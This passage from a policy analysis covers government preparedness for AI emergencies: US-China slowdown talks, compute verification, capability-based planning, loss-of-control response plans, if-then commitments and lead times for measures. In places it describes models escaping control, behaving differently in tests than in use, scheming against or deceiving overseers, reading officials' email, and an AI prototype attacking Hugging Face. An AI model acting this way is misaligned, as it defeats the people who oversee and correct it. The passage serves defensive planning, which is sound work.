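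The second step has a legal problem in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies might need the government's permission to slow down together. They would probably want Chinese developers to slow down too, so the second step could depend on the third.

Trump rejected the idea on the day his talks with Xi began. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote of AI, adding that this was also China's position (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). VietNamNet reports that he explained that the United States is far ahead and that whoever is ahead does not want to share. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objects to international control in principle. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot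 be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Xi Jinping, by contrast, called for "a race of catching up with one another" that nobody has to lose. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, wants China and the United States to discuss global rules and standards for AI, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither leader offered to slow down in these statements. Tom's Hardware reports a suggestion from China that a slowdown could be a way to hold back Chinese AI.

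A freeze on AI development would preserve the American lead, which China would resent, while Trump would not accept a pause that let China catch up. A ceiling that neither country had reached might be easier to accept. Both could keep working until their models reached an agreed level of capability, then stop for tests. The United States would get there first and have to wait, so its leaders would agree only if they feared the next models more than losing part of their lead.

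Kratsios's objection is weaker against a deal between two governments than against a world regulator. Trump himself pressed for nuclear arms control talks with Russia and China during the September visit, according to the White House account reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Like an arms control agreement, an AI agreement could leave enforcement to the countries that signed it, though each would still have to check whether the other was complying.

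### What could inspectors verify?

| Object | What outsiders can check now | What they cannot yet check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Approximate numbers, from the records of the few companies that make them | The location of every chip, especially smuggled ones |
| Data centres | The site and rough size of large ones, from satellite images and power supplies | Small or well-hidden sites, and what the chips are computing |
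| Training runs | Logs that a developer chooses to show | Whether those logs are complete |
| Research done by AI | Very little beyond companies' own accounts | How fast algorithms are improving |

Power use makes the biggest sites hard to hide. If each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. But power use would look much the same whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

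Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the developer's records. If a secret run used 10 per cent of the chips at a site, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5 per cent of the time. If the run used only 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. The method also requires that inspectors know about every site and that a state with physical control of the chips has not tampered with them. Today's chips do not routinely keep such records for foreign inspectors.

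A limit on large training runs might also fail to restrict the research behind an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could do that research through many small experiments. Outsiders would struggle to tell those experiments from ordinary commercial use.

Imperfect checks matter less if the pause is short. With task length doubling every four months, a country that cheated throughout a three-month pause could end it with AI that completes tasks about 1.7 times as long, compared with eight times as long after a year. Two governments that trusted each other very little might therefore still accept a three-month pause to test a frightening new model, unless progress had already become much faster.

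A brief pause at declared data centres is the most realistic form of slowdown to prepare. Lawyers and engineers could draft the terms now, including which sites would stop, what readings inspectors would take and when work could resume. A permanent ceiling would need much better verification, and probably chips designed for it.

### What could the United Nations and allied groups add?

After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion, and it came into force that October. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. This fits Chatham House's finding that crises speed up existing institutions more often than they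 create new ones, but AI has no equivalent agency to speed up.

The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 expert members. Governments also hold an annual meeting on AI governance. Within months, the panel could assess a public incident or help countries agree on terms. It cannot inspect a developer or order anyone to stop, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

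The UN can still bring the United States and China together. Secretary-General António Guterres had urged them to talk before the September summit, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). They have also co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, as People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* notes, but these are not binding. The Security Council could adopt binding measures, but either country can veto them. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, while the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern it at all.

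National AI institutes could contribute more of the technical work. Nine countries, including the United States and Britain, and the EU launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together. Within months, they could produce a common form for reporting incidents and shared tests. Most of the institutes have no legal power over developers. China is not a member of the network, but the institutes could still publish their methods for Chinese testers to try.

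Allied governments have another advantage because a runaway model might rent computers on their territory. Parties to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, already keep contacts available around the clock to help with urgent requests for evidence. The United States and most of its allies belong to the convention, but China does not. China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). If the Hangzhou model spread to both groups of countries, officials would need someone with both contact lists. Singapore and other states that work closely with both powers could prepare to fill that role without waiting for a treaty, though they could not compel either power to answer.

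## What could governments prepare in a short window?

A government can appoint a crisis leader, draft a law or buy spare generators for its hospitals without a rival's consent. But it has to decide what to do first, because money and skilled staff are limited and nobody knows which emergency will come, or when. Useful measures take anywhere from a few weeks to years, so a late start would rule many of them out.

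### Choosing measures without a forecast

Capability-based planning lets governments set priorities without first agreeing which disaster is most likely. Planners imagine many emergencies, work out what the government would need to do in each, and look for capabilities that would help in many of them. Defence planners have long used it, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI.

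The work starts with a varied set of scenarios. The team chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they set three questions with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations to cover. For loss of control, they asked whether a few people or many have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Using fixed questions makes it harder to fill the list with whatever is in the news. American planners had this problem in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed their list of capabilities.

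Next, the planners list capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. For each capability in each scenario, they ask whether it is needed, whether a competent government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and for the harm that using it would cause. A harm score of 3 means damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were previously in little danger.

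The last step is to apply a decision rule. Under the no-regret rule, a capability gets one point for each scenario in which it is applicable (*A* = 1), at least partly effective (*E* ≥ 2) and not severely harmful (*X* ≤ 2). The scores in this example are invented. Each cell lists effectiveness first and harm second.

| Capability | Escaped model | AI-designed virus | Cyberattack on hospitals | Seizure of power | No-regret points |
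|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a named official in charge | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Run essential services without networks | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | not applicable | 2 |
| Shut down rented computers | 3, 2 | not applicable | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |

The named official ranks first overall but scores no points in the seizure of power scenario, because the plotters might be the people who give that official orders. Shutting down rented computers works very well against the escaped model, but in the cyberattack it would also switch off machines that hospitals need. The name "no-regret" is too strong, because the rule can favor a capability that causes serious harm in one scenario.

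If only a decisive effect counts (*E* = 3, with *X* still at most 2), the order reverses, with the named official getting no points and the other two getting one each. The method also weights every scenario equally. A government that thinks an escape is ten times as likely as a coup could weight the scores accordingly, but that would rely on the kind of forecast the method is meant to avoid.

#### What the pilot found

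Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that all but one would need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the other 11 useless. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentrations of power, but 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This pattern is plausible because most governments already have health and cybersecurity agencies.

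Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive effects. Under that rule, getting institutions moving qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use ranked first with 32 per cent.

The team rightly call these results provisional. They had no panel of outside experts, so they assigned the ratings themselves, and their ratings for anything no state has tried are informed guesses. Another team would have chosen different scenarios. Theirs are closer to the rapid take-off in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* than to its slowest future, which may make preparation look more urgent. They also rated each capability as if the ones that normally come before it, such as detection, were missing. This keeps the ratings separate but may make later capabilities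 seem more essential.

A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would need 1,820 assessments, even if only one expert assessed each pairing. Other researchers have also had to rely on expert judgement. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American specialists for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) because so little is known about which measures would work.

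Two of the pilot's recommendations don't depend on the exact scores. Governments could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators would help them. Both cost very little. If the finding about indispensable capabilities holds up, a government with only a few months should also put in place everything it needs for one plausible emergency before it starts preparing for others.

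### A plan for losing control of a model

Loss of control had the largest gap in the pilot and also has the fewest written plans. Players in Predd and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a response plan written in advance. In October 2025, RAND researchers Benjamin Boudreaux, Michael Vermeer, Kamaria Horton and Nidhi Kalra published an argument for such plans and an outline for starting one. Mengesha and colleagues value the work's depth but point out that it covers only one class of threat.

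A plan has to settle how officials would detect a loss of control, when they would treat it as an emergency and how they would contain it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses at all three stages. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers' safety policies have no consistent approach to raising the alarm and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Firewalls and malware scanners are necessary but may not be enough, and containment could fail if the AI had already gained control of substantial resources. To speed up detection and response, the report recommends tracking computing power, giving developers' employees a protected way to report concerns, and holding regular drills.

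Officials can borrow a drafting method from cybersecurity. Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, describe five steps, which would look something like this for an escaped model:

1. Gather information: find out which companies rent out large numbers of advanced chips, and which essential services a model could reach.
2. Set objectives: stop the copying, keep hospitals running and preserve the evidence.
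3. Develop courses of action: these might range from closing a few accounts to disconnecting a whole region's data centres.
4. Draft the plan: give each task to a named office.
5. Look for weaknesses in the plan: for example, the model might be reading the officials' email.

Agencies would then have to distribute the plan, practise it and keep it up to date. An out-of-date telephone number could make the rest of the work useless.

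The plan should also separate mild warning signs from serious ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including covert scheming, deception and manipulation of the people in charge. It grades their severity so that technical staff and executives can agree on proportionate responses before the situation becomes critical.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which people could regain control of an AI through extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it at all. Containment plans are useless if control cannot be regained, so governments would have to limit beforehand what an AI could reach and attack. If control could be regained, leaders might still hesitate to make the sacrifices containment requires. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing to order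 drastic action if the country could keep supplying food, medicine and power. For example, a prime minister is more likely to disconnect a region's data centres if its hospitals can manage without them for a week.

Planning would also have to continue after the first scare. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends keeping emergency plans, limits on deployment and technical monitoring in place indefinitely once society becomes vulnerable. This would need permanent funding, and funding for dangers that have not materialised is easy to cut.

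### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have particular safeguards ready if an AI model reaches a particular capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model would give this person a chance of more than 10 per cent of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer could offer it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get such help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer unable to do both should not release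 the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about the speed of AI can accept this promise. Those who expect dangerous models soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect them much later, or never, have to do little more than test. Testing is hard, though, because the ideal experiment would involve making a real weapon, so testers have to use harmless substitutes or easier questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when a model gets close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

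Governments could, like AI developers, commit in advance to specific actions if a danger appears. For example, if American and British testers both confirmed that a model could break into hospital networks unaided, the cyber agency would send hospitals emergency instructions within a day, and the finance ministry would release money already set aside for repairs. Governments would bear most of the cost only if the danger arose. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' commitments trigger only the developers' own measures, so a state still has to decide who would act for it and with what authority and staff.

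The main weakness of the approach is that people can abandon a promise when it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky himself suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's current policy, adopted in February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Karnofsky also warned in 2024 that the framework might not be mature enough if very dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. The framework is better suited to sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent than to harms that build up from many small incidents, such as gradual job losses.

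*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI has already passed thresholds at which a careful person in 2020 might have promised to pause development, such as models appearing to deceive people or to fake good behaviour. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. Alternatively, the imagined thresholds may have been too vague, because "deceptive behaviour" covers both an odd result in a contrived experiment and a real attempt to escape. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its reason for each threshold, so that it would have to explain in public why it was dropping one.

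### Sorting measures by lead time

The time bands below are rough estimates. They assume that ministers want the measures and that nobody takes them to court.

| Time needed | Measure | What it would change in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four months | Named lead officials, with deputies | Agencies would not spend the first hours arguing over who is in charge |
| | Tested contact lists | A cloud company could confirm at 3 a.m. that a request was genuine |
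| | Written legal opinions | Ministers would know which orders a court would probably uphold |
| | Short exercises | Staff would discover missing information before they needed it |
| Up to a year | Technical staff with security clearance | Officials could interpret a developer's logs and secret intelligence for themselves |
| | Secure testing facilities | Testers could check a developer's claim without exposing the model to theft |
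| | Standby contracts | Repair crews and outside testers could start without a tender |
| | Hardened infrastructure | Water and hospitals would keep running while engineers cut off infected networks |
| Longer | Statutes | Officials could order a company to stop a dangerous internal model |
| | Treaties | Foreign governments would have agreed to help, or to admit inspectors |
| | Welfare systems | People who suddenly lost their jobs would have money within weeks |

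#### Up to four months

In September 2025 about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives met in the US Capitol to discuss preparations that would be worthwhile however AI developed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the options from the meeting, including contingency plans, secure channels for companies to report worrying behaviour, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Governments can do these things with people they already employ.

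That centre's history suggests that four months is realistic. President George W. Bush announced its predecessor, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, in January 2003, and it opened on 1 May with staff borrowed from existing agencies. An AI centre could start the same way, although it would have a much smaller pool of experts to borrow from.

Legal opinions are quick to write, but they do not create new powers. In the United States, lawyers writing an honest opinion would have to acknowledge the gap in the law on models used only inside a company. It would still be better for the President to know about the gap in advance, so that White House staff could prepare to persuade the company to cooperate and to ask Congress for a new law.

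A plan written this quickly would have faults. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that risk-management measures should be released early and improved through use, as AI products are. This is good advice for contact lists and reporting forms, which are easy to correct. It is riskier for measures such as a regional shutdown, where mistakes would harm hospitals.

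#### Up to a year

Recruitment determines how quickly governments could complete much of the middle group. American federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to hire someone, and a top-secret clearance has taken about eight months. If the clearance process starts only after hiring is complete, a specialist whose recruitment begins in January could start secret work in December. Agencies could save most of that time by borrowing people who already have clearance, for instance from the nuclear weapons laboratories. They could also clear outside experts now and call on them only in an emergency.

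Only some infrastructure work can be finished within a year. A hospital can store backups offline, separate its medical devices from its office computers and practise working from paper records. But large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive. In a short window, it would make sense to order the transformers anyway and spend the year on work that can be finished in time.

#### Longer than a year

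A government can shorten the wait for a statute or treaty by drafting it early. Britain's Coronavirus Bill went to Parliament on 19 March 2020 and became law six days later. Officials had prepared much of it as a draft law on pandemic influenza after Exercise Cygnus. But members of Parliament had less than a week to examine more than 300 pages of emergency powers. A draft AI law could go to a parliamentary committee now, while there is time to look for the kinds of abuse that Cato fears.

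Emergency welfare payments also depend heavily on earlier work. Britain's furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people whose jobs had stopped, opened for claims a month after the government announced it in March 2020. It could open so quickly because employers had been reporting wages electronically since 2013. In the United States, many state computer systems were too old to calculate a share of each person's former wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned. To help people quickly after sudden job losses, a country could start by improving its payment records, long before it decides who should get money and how much.

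A joint slowdown could give governments longer to do all this, but no government can count on one while Trump opposes it.

### How fast did Operation Warp Speed and Britain's AI institute move?

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December, 210 days later. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop. The programme began with almost $10 billion and supported several vaccines based on different technologies, in case some failed. It also paid companies to make doses before trials had shown whether they worked, which saved months but would have wasted a lot of money if the results had been bad.

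By May 2020, however, much of the work was already done. Moderna's vaccine had entered human trials on 16 March, 66 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The US military's research agency had begun funding Moderna's work in 2013, and researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine uses. Congress had also created emergency authorisation for vaccines in 2004 and protected their makers from many lawsuits in 2005.

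The programme also gets some credit that others deserve. Pfizer, whose vaccine with BioNTech was the first to be authorised, took no development money from it, although a government order worth $1.95 billion guaranteed a buyer. Vaccinating people also proved harder than making the vaccine. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. States had to do most of the vaccinating and had received much less money and planning help.

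Britain's AI institute began as a £100 million taskforce, which the government announced on 24 April 2023 and modelled on its vaccine taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He later said that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher at the time. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) on 2 November, 192 days after the announcement. It published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, almost 13 months after the announcement.

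The UK's AI Safety Institute had advantages that many countries would lack. Google DeepMind was already based in London, nearby universities were training AI researchers, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak personally supported the work. In June 2023 he announced that three leading developers had promised early or priority access to their models, though the institute had no power to enforce these voluntary promises. The institute showed how fast a government can hire experts and start testing, but it did not have to compel an unwilling company to cooperate.

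Both programmes had strong political support, plenty of money and years of useful work behind them, and both still took more than six months to produce their main results. They are also well known partly because they succeeded. In May 2020 the British health service began testing a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, and in June it abandoned the design because the app recognised only about 4 per cent of iPhones. A working replacement came out in September. A government with four months to prepare for a dangerous model would therefore do better to put existing institutions and technical systems under clear leadership, and sign contracts with outside experts, than to plan around a new institution or system.

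### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI, like electricity, will change society over decades. They think the pace depends less on inventing new methods than on turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Users also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can kill people. A widely used program for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

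Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give AI power over people. Companies can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it and keep a person in charge of important decisions. They want policymakers to focus on resilience, meaning the ability to prevent harm from spreading and to recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because this would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences, and there might be no one to take over if those organisations failed.

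The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for most jobs. Even if a new model passes a test, a hospital will not replace its doctors in six months. The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on customers. OpenAI's prototype could attack Hugging Face without any business having adopted it. A developer can also use a new model in its own research almost immediately, and METR's findings suggest that this has already sped up work at Anthropic.

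The evidence so far makes a policy based only on slow adoption hard to defend, because some dangers could appear inside an AI developer before the technology is widely adopted. It does not rule out Narayanan and Kapoor's view, however. They could reply that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of ordinary security, that better isolation and a quicker response to the alarms might have prevented it, and that the damage was limited. They could also argue that faster AI research is still a long way from a transformed economy.

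The choice between the two views affects policy more than some lists of "no-regrets" measures suggest. In a background paper for the Capitol meeting, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists notes that some measures could be essential if AGI is close but unnecessary or even harmful if AI develops gradually. Opening up models might spread dangerous tools along with the benefits, and restricting them to prevent misuse could hold back safety research.

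| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If arrival is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and independent testing | Helps government to buy and regulate AI | Lets officials check alarming claims |
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals common faults | May give the first warning |
| Offline backups and manual services | Help against criminals, storms and faulty updates | Make drastic containment affordable |
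| Better payment records for welfare | Help in any recession | Speed up help after mass job losses |
| Plan for shutting down a region's data centres | Probably sits unused | Could stop a model from spreading |
| Computing power held in reserve for the state | Expensive and mostly idle | Lets government run tests and defences at once |
| State-run AGI project | Could waste hundreds of billions of dollars | Might give control of the technology, or start a race |

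The first four measures are worth having on either view. The last three are useful mainly if arrival is sudden, and they differ greatly in cost. A shutdown plan needs a few engineers and lawyers for several months, so a government could write one even if it thought a sudden arrival unlikely. Reserving computing power can wait until there is better evidence of danger, as long as contracts already allow the state to claim it quickly. A state-run project needs much stronger justification. Participants at the Capitol meeting doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI would be feasible, because private companies do most of the research and much of it is international.

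A team of 100 specialists would be a good investment, but it would cost $40 million a year, or $400 million over ten years, assuming $400,000 a year per specialist including offices and equipment. If transformative AI took 30 years to arrive, most of the original team would have retired by then. They would still have been useful in the meantime, for example by testing the AI that the government was buying for hospitals. A team that did nothing but wait for an emergency would be harder to justify, and its best people would probably leave.

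### The cost of false alarms

In February 1976 a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and tests showed that the virus had spread around the base. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. There was roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

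Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for combining two decisions. Making the vaccine in the spring was sensible because factories needed months. The decision to inject everyone could have waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. AI planners could likewise sign contracts, draft orders and install equipment early, but require fresh evidence before anyone used them.

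Governments would have to give some orders before they knew whether an alarm was genuine. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a group of data centres for two days costs $500 million and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the alarm were genuine. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of a genuine alarm is above 2.5 per cent ($500 million divided by $20 billion). If customers had backups and the shutdown cost only $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent, so backups make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

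The calculation leaves out the support a government loses with each false alarm. A hospital that had to cancel operations for nothing may ignore the next order. Governments could preserve some trust by compensating the businesses and public services they interrupted and publicly explaining what went wrong. The compensation fund would need to exist beforehand. Otherwise, an official deciding at night would have to guess whether the finance ministry would pay.
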